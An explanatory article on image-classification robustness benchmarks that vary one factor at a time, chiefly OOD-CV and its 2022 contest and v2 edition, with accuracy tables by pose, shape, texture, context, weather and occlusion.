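# Image benchmarks that vary one factor at a time in real photographs: pose, shape, texture, background and weather

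## Why test one property of a photograph at a time

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a photograph by choosing one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "dragonfly" or "lighthouse". The programs that do this are neural networks, which learn from examples. Engineers run a large collection of labelled photographs, the training set, through the network and adjust its internal numbers until its labels match the human ones. They then run the network on photographs not used in training, the test set. Its accuracy is the share of these that it labels correctly.

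Much of this work rests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that an annual contest made standard. The organisers chose 1,000 kinds of object, called classes. They searched Flickr and other image search engines for the class names in several languages, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. From 2012 the contest had 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (checks during development) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers did not release the answers to the final test, so papers usually report accuracy on the validation photographs.

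The validation and test photographs came from the same kinds of search as the training photographs and passed the same checks. Researchers call such a test in-distribution, or IID (independently and identically distributed). High accuracy on it means that the network performs well on new photographs similar to those it was trained on.

Suppose a network is trained on ordinary photographs of cars, parked on a street and seen from the side in daylight. An in-distribution test uses more photographs of that kind. Photographs of a car on a workshop lift seen from below, a car in thick fog, and a promotional car shaped like a hot dog are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning each differs from the training photographs in at least one respect. Here, the differences are in pose, weather and shape. A property like these, which changes the picture but not the correct label ("car"), is called a nuisance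 factor, or factor for short. Engineers need to know which factor causes a network to fail because the remedies differ. For example, adding photographs of foggy streets may not help a network that fails on cars seen from below.

### Two hard test sets with one score each

Two well-known test sets go beyond ImageNet's ordinary photographs without separating the factors. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from photographs that a network misclassified. They chose 200 ImageNet classes so that confusing any two would be an egregious mistake, and downloaded pictures of them from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing site. They then ran ten crops of each picture through two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, adapted to the 200 classes in slightly different ways. If either copy classified any crop correctly, or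 gave the right answer more than 15% confidence, the researchers deleted the picture. They also capped each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, at 15 pictures, and picked clear, unambiguous photographs from the remainder by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap left 1,452, and they selected 80 of those. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total.

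Networks that weren't used to filter the ImageNet-A photographs also failed on them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the filtering network, got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%.

ImageNet-A includes only photographs that fooled ResNet-50, whatever the reason. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues listed several reasons. Some errors came from colour and texture, and others from the surroundings, as when a hummingbird feeder led to the answer "hummingbird". Sometimes a network overgeneralized and labelled tricycles as bicycles. In a series of frames of one swimming alligator, the answer changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A single accuracy figure combines all these kinds of error.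 The same paper reports 28.2% accuracy for DeiT-base, a larger and newer network, against 2.17% for a ResNet-50. The improvement is large, but the figures don't show whether DeiT-base copes better with odd colours, with misleading surroundings or with something nobody listed.

ImageNet-R was built differently but has a related problem. The R stands for renditions, such as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's collectors had told their annotators to leave such pictures out, and Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered them for *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowd workers confirm that each picture showed a lighthouse, and had graduate students check the results again. The set holds 30,000 renditions of 200 classes. A ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes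 and 63.9% of the renditions.

ImageNet-R was designed to test whether networks rely too heavily on surface texture, and a rendition does change the texture. But an embroidered lighthouse also has a simplified outline and unnatural colours, and it stands on cloth instead of a cliff. The 56-point gap combines the effects of all these changes. The paper that introduced ImageNet-R criticises earlier test sets for varying several factors at once "in unspecified ways", which is also a fairly good description of ImageNet-R.

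A total score, the accuracy over a whole test set, can hide large differences between networks, and it depends partly on the mixture of pictures the collectors happened to find. Suppose half the pictures in a test set show fog and the other half show odd poses. Network A labels 90% of the foggy pictures and 30% of the odd poses correctly, and network B does the reverse, so both have a total score of 60%. If four-fifths of the pictures were foggy instead, network A would score 78% and network B 42%, although neither network had changed. A factor score is the accuracy on only those photographs in which one given factor is unusual, so it does not depend on this mixture. The drop for a factor is the in-distribution accuracy minus the factor score, in percentage points.

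Two teams built test sets with a score for each factor because existing sets revealed mistakes without explaining them. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, make this criticism of sets such as ImageNet-A. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, acknowledge that ImageNet-A shows the value of testing on real photographs, but note that it cannot isolate the factor responsible for a mistake.

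### Networks that learn from the web

ImageNet's million or so training photographs are few by today's standards. Many vision systems now build on a web-trained model, a network trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images that engineers reuse for many tasks. These models come in two main kinds.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images paired with the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Both are trained together on batches of 32,768 pairs, so that each image's numbers lie close to those of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch. To classify photographs without further training, an engineer feeds the class names to the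 text network and gives each photograph the label whose numbers are closest to its own. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the test task, although CLIP's training data certainly included pictures of cars with the word "car" beside them. CLIP equalled the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

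Meta's DINO models learn from images alone, without text. Training pushes the network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) selected 1,689 million images from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, aiming for balanced coverage. They added images resembling those in established research collections, and also added several such collections directly, including ImageNet's training photographs, which alone supplied one training batch in ten. These networks have no class names, so to classify images with them, engineers train a small classifier on their outputs or align those outputs with text in a separate step.

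### Unusual compared with what

Zhao and colleagues make it a rule of their data collection that out-of-distribution (OOD) data can be defined only against a reference distribution. This is the set of photographs, normally the training set, with which a test photograph is compared. A car in fog is unusual if the training cars were all in sunshine, but routine if the network was trained on motorway camera images taken over a winter.

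OOD-CV collected unusual test pictures, and three annotators also removed training photographs that were too similar to them. An OOD-CV photograph is therefore unusual partly because similar ones were deleted from the training set. Idrissi and colleagues instead had annotators compare each ImageNet photograph with three typical pictures of its class, which were the ones a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest confidence, so the two projects can mean different things when they call a pose unusual.

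Web-trained models learn from such large and mixed collections that many supposedly unusual test pictures may be ordinary for them. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP was much more robust to changed test sets than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of that robustness came from training on the same kinds of pictures. The team removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, then labelled thousands of its images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous and trained classifiers to sort the rest. By their strict count, at least 7.9% of the remaining collection, some 16 million images, were renditions, against at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

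They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on renditions, after removing stray photographs from the test sets. A model trained only on natural images scored 17.8%. One trained with 13 million of those images replaced by renditions scored 40.8%, and one trained on a random sample of 57 million LAION images scored 39.6%. On natural test images, the first two models scored 39.7% and 39.0%. So a cartoon lighthouse is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but largely in-distribution for CLIP, and the same ImageNet-R score means different things for the two.

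These were small models with low accuracies. But on most rendition sets, the natural-only model had about 0.4 times the accuracy of its counterpart at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images, which gives some support to the team's view that larger models would behave similarly. The experiment tested only changes in style. The team expects similar results for other kinds of change, but it would be rash to assume that the web has as many pictures of cars seen from below as it has cartoons. Checking would require counting such pictures, and although three people can look through ten thousand training photographs, 400 million is too many.

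### Four ways to hold the rest of the picture fixed

To attribute a drop in performance to one factor, a researcher has to keep the other properties of the test photographs as they are in the reference distribution. Any other property that changes with the factor and may cause part of the drop is a confound. Researchers can control nearly everything in a laboratory or with computer-generated images, but Zhao and colleagues note that such control is feasible for only a limited number of objects and may not carry over to real scenes. Researchers who build test sets from real photographs have found four ways to approximate this control.

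Zhao and colleagues collected photographs that are unusual in one of five factors: shape, pose, texture, context (the object's surroundings) or weather. They searched the web for a class name together with a word likely to bring up something odd, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman", and discarded by hand any picture that was unusual in more than one factor. This finds oddities that would be expensive to stage. But the control relies on an annotator's judgement that nothing else in the picture is unusual, and a hot-dog car may well also have a strange paint job and a crowd around it.

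Other teams label an existing set of photographs. Annotators for ImageNet-X marked which of sixteen factors set each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs apart from the typical ones. CounterAnimal, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, divides iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. Labels can also come from records made when the picture was taken. In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues also built StreetView StoreFronts, which contains shop fronts cropped from Google's street photographs and sorted into 20 types of business. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each further test set changes the year, the country or the camera and keeps the other two the same. Changing the year or the camera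 made relatively little difference, while changing the country to France roughly doubled the error rate. The researchers noticed that French shop fronts differ in architecture and design, so changing even a cleanly recorded attribute such as country can change several visual properties at once.

A benchmark can control the factors in a photograph when it is taken, by instructing the photographer. *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, borrowed the idea of controls from experimental science, where they stop a subject from succeeding through an accidental correlation. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its photographs came from crowd workers, with the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint under control. ObjectNet sets these factors at random rather than holding them constant. This breaks the usual link between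 an object and its setting, so a network cannot use the fact that, for example, frying pans tend to be on stoves. It also means that several factors may be unusual in the same photograph.

The strictest control comes from photographing the same object or place again. For *ACDC* (2021), a set of driving scenes, the team recorded the same places in normal daylight conditions and in fog, at night, in rain or in snow. They allowed only one adverse condition per recording, so they recorded fog by day, without rain or snow. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains photographs of the same sample with the light on or off and with different camera settings. Two photographs of the same object or scene that differ, as far as possible, in only one factor form a matched pair, which removes most doubt about whether the test objects were simply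 harder. This kind of control makes the photographs somewhat less realistic. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) notes that the camera in ImageNet-ES faces a monitor displaying the object, so the light in the room never falls on the object itself. Retaking a picture also works only for conditions that can change around a fixed object, such as light, weather and camera settings, so it can't isolate the effect of the object's shape.

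## OOD-CV: web photographs chosen because one property is unusual

OOD-CV is a set of web photographs of ten kinds of object, each photograph unusual in a single factor. Zhao and colleagues released it in November 2021 under the name ROBIN and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2022. The abstract on the conference's website still uses the name ROBIN, and people who have used the dataset refer to its "ROBIN training set".

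Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain how they chose the factors in *OOD-CV-v2*, the paper on an enlarged edition of the benchmark. Each factor concerns one part of a three-dimensional scene that can change independently, such as an object, its surface, its surroundings or the weather, and a person can judge it by eye with reasonable effort. Shape and pose are geometric factors, because they change the object's outline and which of its sides face the camera. Texture, context and weather are appearance factors, because they change colours and patterns in the picture but not the object's geometry.

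### From PASCAL3D+ to 2,632 test photographs

The reference distribution is PASCAL3D+, an older collection of photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. It gives each object's class, a box around it and its orientation relative to the camera. The team kept ten of its classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. They dropped bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough unusual examples.

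All ten object categories in OOD-CV are rigid, which is practical because three angles describe how a bus is turned and one computer model of the bus fits every photograph of it. Neither is possible for a cat, which changes shape as it moves. But OOD-CV therefore gives no direct evidence about animals, which make up a large part of ImageNet.

The Google keyword searches also returned pictures with several unusual factors, which the team discarded by hand. The paper shows four of these, and all four combine an odd setting with an odd shape, pose or texture. Such combinations are to be expected, since promotional cars stand at fairs and overturned cars lie in ditches. The filter therefore probably removed many pictures of odd objects where they are usually found, and kept those that happened to be taken in an ordinary place.

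Zhao and colleagues published no measurement of how much the other factors still varied, so it is hard to check how well the filter worked. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark that uses image generators to change one factor gradually, gives the difficulty of keeping annotated factors separate in real photographs as one reason for its approach.

Next, three annotators removed PASCAL3D+ training photographs that looked too similar to the new test pictures. The team published the removed photographs, so anyone can see what the annotators counted as too similar.

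The last step was labelling. An annotator drew a box around each object and chose the most similar computer-aided design (CAD) model from the set supplied with PASCAL3D+. The annotator then marked several key points, such as the corners of a windscreen, and software used them to rotate the model until it lined up with the object in the photograph. The model's angle gives the object's 3D pose. At least two other annotators checked each result. The work took about 15 minutes per picture, or more than 650 hours for the 2,632 new pictures.

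### Why pose and shape needed a different method

The team could rely on the web search for texture, context and weather. PASCAL3D+ consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so it has nothing like a car covered in fur or a boat in a living room. Pose and shape are harder because PASCAL3D+ already shows objects from many angles and in many designs, so few new photographs of cars would show a pose it lacks.

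The team therefore used the existing pose and shape labels to split the PASCAL3D+ photographs so that the test set contained only poses and shapes absent from the training set. They then added web photographs with unusual poses and shapes.

This gives the word "unusual" two meanings within one benchmark. A furry car is unusual to almost anyone. But if the division happened to put all rear views of buses in the test part, a bus seen from behind would count as an unusual pose, even though it is a common sight.

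The choice of photographs also affects comparisons between factors. The size of the drop for pose depends on which poses the team withheld and how much these differ from the ones they kept. The drop for texture depends on how unusual the pictures returned by Google were. Zhao and colleagues had no common scale for the two, so a larger drop for pose than for texture shows only that these poses were harder for the network than these textures, not that networks are inherently worse at pose.

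### Classification: weather did the most damage

The team trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes over the training photographs, at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels. It reached 85.2% accuracy on ordinary test photographs from PASCAL3D+. The table gives its score on each factor, the drops, and the share of its in-distribution accuracy that it kept.

| Unusual factor | Group | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Share kept (%) |
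|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | geometric | 73.2 | 12.0 | 85.9 |
| Pose | geometric | 73.8 | 11.4 | 86.6 |
| Texture | appearance | 76.2 | 9.0 | 89.4 |
| Context | appearance | 78.7 | 6.5 | 92.4 |
| Weather | appearance | 69.2 | 16.0 | 81.2 |

Each factor has roughly 450 to 570 test photographs. With 500 photographs and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error from sampling is about 2 points for each score and nearly 3 for the difference between two factors. Weather is clearly harder than context, by 9.5 points. The scores for shape and pose are too close to tell apart, and the 4 points between weather and shape could be chance. The photographs also differ in which objects they show (the weather pictures include no chairs, dining tables or sofas), so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the mix of classes.

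Before classification, OOD-CV cropped each photograph to the box around its object, which removed most of the context. A car in a swimming pool became a car with some blue around the edges. Unusual context caused the smallest drop of the five factors, 6.5 points, but that figure is better read as the effect of whatever surroundings remained in the box.

Cropping removes much less of the weather, because fog and falling snow lie between the camera and the object and remain even in a tight crop. This may partly explain why weather was the hardest factor and context the easiest.

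### Detection and 3D pose estimation rank the factors differently

The box and pose labels allowed the team to run two more tests on the same kinds of picture. In object detection, the network has to draw a box around each object in a whole photograph and name it. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The usual score, mAP@50 (mean average precision at 50% overlap), reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are wrong, averaged over classes. The team tested two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

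In 3D pose estimation, the network estimates an object's orientation relative to the camera. The score is the share of objects whose estimated orientation is within 30 degrees of the true one.

Weather hurt classifiers most, while changes in context and shape hurt detectors and pose estimators most. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks depend on different visual cues. This is plausible for pose estimation, because a network that has learned to infer angles from the outlines of saloon cars gets little useful information from the outline of a car shaped like a hot dog.

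The explanation is less clear for detection. The detectors worked on whole photographs and the classifiers on crops, so the surroundings could mislead a detector in ways they couldn't mislead a classifier. A detector also has to find the object among everything else in the scene. Unusual context may have hurt detection so much because of the task, the lack of cropping, or both. Running the classifiers on uncropped photographs as well would have helped to separate these explanations.

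Still, the result is a useful warning that the hardest factor depends on the task. A carmaker that needs a detector might gain more from collecting images with unusual backgrounds than images of fog, even if fog lowers classification scores more.

### Data augmentation helps with appearance

A common remedy for poor results on unusual pictures is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training photographs. The team tried three versions on the ResNet-50. Style transfer repaints each photograph in the style of a painting, so that the network cannot depend on surface texture. AugMix puts each photograph through several random chains of simple edits, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. Adversarial training searches for the tiny change to the pixels that most misleads the network, then trains the network on the changed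 picture.

AugMix raised accuracy on weather from 69.2% to 75.2%, recovering 6 of the 16 points lost. AugMix and style transfer made almost no difference on shape and pose, and some methods lowered accuracy in some cases. Zhao and colleagues describe the effects of current methods as marginal.

The split between geometric and appearance factors probably arises because edits to colour and contrast can produce pictures that look somewhat like photographs taken in fog or poor light, but no edit to a picture of a parked car can produce its underside, since that information isn't in the picture. Rotating the photograph turns the car within the picture plane, but still shows the same side of it.

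OOD-CV did not test AugMix on detectors because AugMix's image-mixing step is harder to carry out for detection. The paper therefore doesn't show whether AugMix would help detectors in bad weather.

### Two changes of design

The team also tested whether a network's design affects how well it withstands the unusual factors. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters and combines their outputs layer by layer. Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, divides the picture into patches and combines information from patches within neighbourhoods that shift from layer to layer. Some earlier studies had found transformers more robust. The team trained both networks and MobileNetV3-Large, a smaller convolutional network, with the same settings and found no significant difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers.

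This seems to conflict with the large lead that the transformer DeiT-base had over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. But Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, which puts any ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. OOD-CV's collectors chose unusual pictures without using a network, so their comparison is fairer on this question, although it covers only ten classes and three networks of modest size, one of them a transformer.

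A third design did make a difference for geometric factors. NeMo (neural mesh models) estimates pose using a simple 3D mesh for each object class, made of points joined by lines. During training, it learns a list of numbers for each point that describes how that part of the object looks in photographs. It makes these lists as different as it can from each other and from the background.

To estimate the pose of a car, NeMo turns the photograph into a grid of similar lists. It then projects its mesh onto the picture at a trial angle, measures how well the lists on the mesh match those in the grid, and adjusts the angle until the match stops improving. The team compared it with a ResNet-50 that classifies the angle into one of a set of ranges.

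The ResNet-50 can only connect patterns of pixels with angles that occurred in training. NeMo's program includes the effect of turning an object. If the network has learned what a wheel and a bonnet look like, the mesh shows where they should appear from an angle missing from the training photographs. NeMo still has to recognise the parts, and fog affects that as it does for any network.

Zhao and colleagues found NeMo more robust to unusual shapes and poses than the ordinary network, though in the paper on the enlarged edition they write only that some results "suggest" an advantage. Three members of the OOD-CV team, Angtian Wang, Adam Kortylewski and Alan Yuille, had created NeMo, so an independent replication would be useful. The comparison covers only pose estimation, so it doesn't show that a classifier built around a mesh would label unusual shapes better.

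### Two unusual properties in the same photograph

Real photographs often have more than one unusual property, and OOD-CV also measured accuracy on such images. An unusual pose lowered the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 11.4 points, and an unusual context lowered it by 6.5. When both were unusual, accuracy fell by 24.5 points to 60.7%.

If the drops from unusual poses and unusual contexts add, the combined drop should be 11.4 + 6.5 = 17.9 points, which gives an accuracy of 67.3%. The network kept 86.6% of its accuracy under unusual poses and 92.4% under unusual contexts, so if the two act independently, it should keep 0.866 × 0.924 = 80.0% under both, which gives an accuracy of about 68%. The observed accuracy is 6.6 points below the first prediction and 7.5 points below the second.

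Adding the two drops is already pessimistic, because it assumes that no picture is lost to both pose and context. If every failure came from pose alone or context alone, the combined loss could not exceed this sum. So, if the combined pictures are otherwise like the rest, the network must fail on at least 6.6% of them only because both properties are unusual at once. One possible explanation is that the network may recognize a car in an odd pose by the road beneath it, and a car in an odd setting by its familiar side view, but can use neither cue when both pose and setting are unusual.

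It is unclear whether the pictures that combine unusual properties are otherwise like the rest. Zhao and colleagues describe their source only as new dataset splits. During collection they had discarded pictures with several unusual properties, and one of the discarded examples they printed combines an odd pose with an odd context. They may well have reused the discarded pictures, but they don't say so.

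If the combined pictures are the ones that failed the single-factor filter, some of the additional 6.6 points might come from other properties that nobody labelled. The filter was intended to exclude such properties from the single-factor pictures, but an overturned car in a ditch may also be dented, muddy, half hidden by grass and photographed in a hurry. A different mix of classes could have the same effect.

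It would be better to photograph the same cars in ordinary and unusual poses, with each pose in both ordinary and unusual places. This would be easy with toys but expensive with buses. Until someone does it, the result is good evidence that pictures with two unusual properties are harder than the factor scores suggest, but weaker evidence that each property makes the other's effect worse. Even the first finding makes it harder to predict accuracy on a real street from a list of factor scores.

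### The 2022 contest and its rules on training data

The OOD-CV team also ran a contest on the benchmark alongside ECCV 2022, with tracks for classification, detection and 3D pose estimation. The organisers added a sixth factor, occlusion, in which something covers part of the object. *OOD-CV Challenge 2022 (Pose Estimation Track)* (2022), posted under the dataset's old name, ROBIN, lists a prize pool of $10,000, of which $3,300 was for pose estimation.

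The OOD-CV organisers allowed training only on the photographs they supplied. They needed to know what a network had been trained on to guarantee that a test picture was unusual in only one respect. This rule excluded CLIP and every other model trained on web data.

The contest organisers also capped in-distribution scores. An entry was valid only if it scored below 91.1% in classification, 79.9 mAP@50 in detection or 68.7% in pose estimation. Otherwise, a team could win with a bigger network that is better at everything, and the results would be poor evidence of robustness. To set each limit, the organisers trained a baseline model five times and added three standard deviations to the average score. If the average for classification was close to the 85.2% of the published ResNet-50, one standard deviation was about 2 points. Retraining the same network could therefore change its score by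 roughly as much as the difference between some of the factors.

The contest banned outside data, with an exception for part of ImageNet. When wooks527 (2022) asked about ImageNet on the contest's forum, in *Questions related with ImageNet-1K Dataset*, the organisers replied that entrants could use its training photographs and class labels, but not its bounding boxes or test set.

That concession weakens the guarantee, because nobody had searched ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs for pictures too similar to the test set, as three annotators had done for PASCAL3D+. ImageNet includes many cars, buses, boats and chairs, and probably some of the poses and shapes that the team had withheld. Some PASCAL3D+ photographs came from ImageNet, so a few of those the team removed may have come back this way.

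NICO, another contest at the same conference, had a stricter rule. It also tests recognition of objects in unfamiliar settings, but it required every network to start from random weights. Zhang et al. (2022) report in *NICO Challenge* that they retrained the models of all top ten teams to make sure of this, and that pretraining on ImageNet considerably biased test results.

### What the winning classifier scored on each factor

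The organisers ranked entries by average performance on the unusual pictures, so each team got one number even though the benchmark was designed to separate factors. The winners of the classification track, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023) from the Hikvision Research Institute in Hangzhou, published their scores for each factor in *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track*. They started with SwinV2-B, a larger and newer relative of Swin-T pretrained on ImageNet, and improved it in two stages.

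In the first stage, the team augmented the training pictures for each factor in turn. They used a separate network to cut out the objects, then distorted, rotated and recoloured them, and pasted them onto unrelated pictures to create odd contexts. They also pasted unrelated items over the objects to imitate occlusion, and added artificial rain, snow, fog and sunshine.

The second stage used the test photographs without their labels. The trained network labelled them, with some mistakes. Two copies of the network then trained on these labels, each helping the other separate labels that were probably right from those that were probably wrong. The team renewed the labels every three rounds.

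The contest had two phases with different test sets. The table shows the winners' accuracy in per cent, rounded to one decimal place. The first three rows are from the first phase, and the last is their final entry, which combines four networks.

| | Ordinary | Shape | Pose | Context | Texture | Occlusion | Weather | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, SwinV2-B alone | 90.9 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 89.2 |
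| Phase 1, with augmentation | 90.8 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Phase 1, with training on test pictures as well | 87.1 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Phase 2, final entry | 90.7 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 98.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

In the first row, SwinV2-B on its own did better on odd textures and bad weather than on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy dropped only 0.3 points for pose. The original paper's ResNet-50 had dropped 9.0 points for texture, 16.0 for weather and 11.4 for pose. The network, the pretraining and possibly the test pictures all differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. But SwinV2-B's higher accuracy in bad weather suggests that the two sets of pictures differ in something besides weather. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was also just under the 91.1% limit, so it is unclear how it would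 have done on either set without the limit.

Augmentation raised the score on occlusion by 8 points and on the other factors by 0 to 1.6. The pose score didn't change, despite the rotated cut-outs, which agrees with AugMix's effect on the ResNet-50. The gain on occlusion may be partly due to how the organisers made those pictures. In the enlarged edition, they created occlusion by pasting animals, plants and people over the objects. If they did the same for the contest, the winners' augmentation closely imitated the test.

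Training on the test pictures raised accuracy on those with unusual contexts by 7 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by almost 4. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the test set containing more unusual pictures than ordinary ones, which shifted the network towards the unusual. The technique is legitimate and could be useful to someone whose camera has just moved to a snowy country, but it changes what the score means, because by the end the network had trained on the supposedly unfamiliar pictures.

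The last row shows a reversal that the winners don't comment on. Texture was the easiest factor throughout phase 1 but by far the hardest in phase 2, at 77.5%, while occlusion went from hardest at the outset to easiest, at 98.0%. Perhaps the organisers found much stranger textures for the second test set. A simpler explanation is that the two columns were swapped by mistake between scoring and publication. If the labels are right, the ranking of factors by difficulty reversed within a few months, between two test sets from the same organisers.

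Detection also became harder in phase 2. *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Object Detection Track* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes similar methods from another Hikvision team. Strong augmentation alone raised their detector's score from 74.4 to 83.2 mAP@50 on the unusual pictures of phase 1, and adding ImageNet photographs of the ten classes raised it to 85.3. Their final combination of detectors scored 86.7 in phase 1 and 73.9 in phase 2. They reported only totals, so readers can't tell whether the 13-point drop came from poses, textures or snow.

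### Later contests moved away from nuisance factors

The workshop continued after 2022, and interest shifted towards models trained on web data. The organisers said they wanted to understand how such models perform in rare situations. The Computer Vision Foundation's list of papers from the October 2023 meeting, *The 2nd Workshop and Challenges for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Computer Vision* (2023), includes a method for adapting CLIP's text prompts to new kinds of images.

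Besides recognising objects in OOD-CV photographs, entrants to the contests could now compete on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where a photograph may show a class that was missing from the training set. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (Feng, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry that took second place at ECCV 2024. It had to separate photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from photographs of other things. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the photographs of ImageNet classes, it also accepted 61% of the others.

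In that contest, "out-of-distribution" refers to a new kind of object, whereas in the original benchmark it refers to a familiar object with an unusual property. A network should still call a car in fog a car, but it should decline to name a kind of object it has never been trained on. Feng and colleagues' scores therefore do not measure how well a network handles unusual pose, texture or weather, even though the workshop has the same name. The organisers also ran a separate contest that summer, from 15 June to 25 August according to ROBIN's *OOD-CV UNICORN Challenge 2024* (2024).

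## OOD-CV-v2: a larger edition that ranks the factors differently

While the contests moved on to other problems, the OOD-CV team enlarged the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues posted OOD-CV-v2 as a preprint in April 2023, revised it that July, and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in December 2024. The new edition has the same ten kinds of object and still takes its ordinary photographs from PASCAL3D+, but the factors' order of difficulty is almost reversed. Unusual context, the mildest factor in 2022, is now the most damaging of the original five.

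### Three times as many pictures

OOD-CV-v2 has 7,983 collected photographs, up from 2,632 in the 2022 edition. The team added Chinese search terms and Baidu, China's dominant search engine, and kept searching for classes with fewer pictures than average. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, each with at least 5,000 approved jobs, drew the bounding boxes for every new picture. Five annotators spent about 2,000 hours fitting the 3D models. The in-distribution test grew from 2,133 photographs to 3,887.

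OOD-CV-v2 is larger overall, but some of its groups have fewer pictures than in the 2022 set. Pictures of dining tables in unusual contexts fell from 59 to 29, dining tables in unusual poses from 65 to 41, and trains with unusual textures from 130 to 118. Unless the counting method changed between the two papers, the team must have removed or relabelled some of the original pictures, which the new paper doesn't mention.

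The training settings also changed. In 2022 the ResNet-50 made 100 passes over the training photographs in batches of 64, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. (The learning rate sets how much each batch changes the network's internal numbers.) For OOD-CV-v2 it made 90 passes in batches of 256, with an initial learning rate of 0.03, which is 300 times as high.

### Occlusion comes from an image editor

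OOD-CV-v2 also includes the sixth factor from the contest, occlusion. The occlusion images are composites, made by pasting cut-outs of animals, plants and people onto pictures from PASCAL3D+. The cut-outs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn around the objects, and they cover 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings. This is an odd choice for a paper that criticises artificial corruptions for carrying over poorly to real scenes.

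*A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (2024) also uses pasted objects, arguing that real pictures of partly hidden objects are scarce and that earlier studies got similar results with pasted and real occlusion. It pasted them onto OOD-CV pictures that were already unusual in another way. The accuracy of one network, adapted to the unusual pictures without their labels, fell from 77.2% to 55.6% when the pasted objects hid 20–40% of the target, and to 40.3% when they hid 60–80%.

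Pasting cut-outs onto photographs has the advantage of allowing a closely matched comparison, because the same photograph can be scored with and without the cut-out. Zhao and colleagues didn't report the results that way. They have 5,779 occluded pictures and only 3,887 ordinary test photographs, so some photographs must either appear more than once or come from outside the ordinary test set. Cars make up 31% of the occluded pictures and 8% of the ordinary ones.

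### The order of difficulty

The table compares the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy in the two editions.

| Unusual factor | Pictures, 2022 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Drop, 2022 (points) | Pictures, v2 | Accuracy, v2 (%) | Drop, v2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 444 | 78.7 | 6.5 | 1,643 | 65.1 | 18.8 |
| Texture | 535 | 76.2 | 9.0 | 1,382 | 67.6 | 16.3 |
| Shape | 563 | 73.2 | 12.0 | 2,250 | 68.7 | 15.2 |
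| Weather | 573 | 69.2 | 16.0 | 1,282 | 71.5 | 12.4 |
| Pose | 517 | 73.8 | 11.4 | 1,426 | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| Occlusion | – | – | – | 5,779 | 58.5 | 25.4 |
| None (in-distribution) | 2,133 | 85.2 | – | 3,887 | 83.9 | – |

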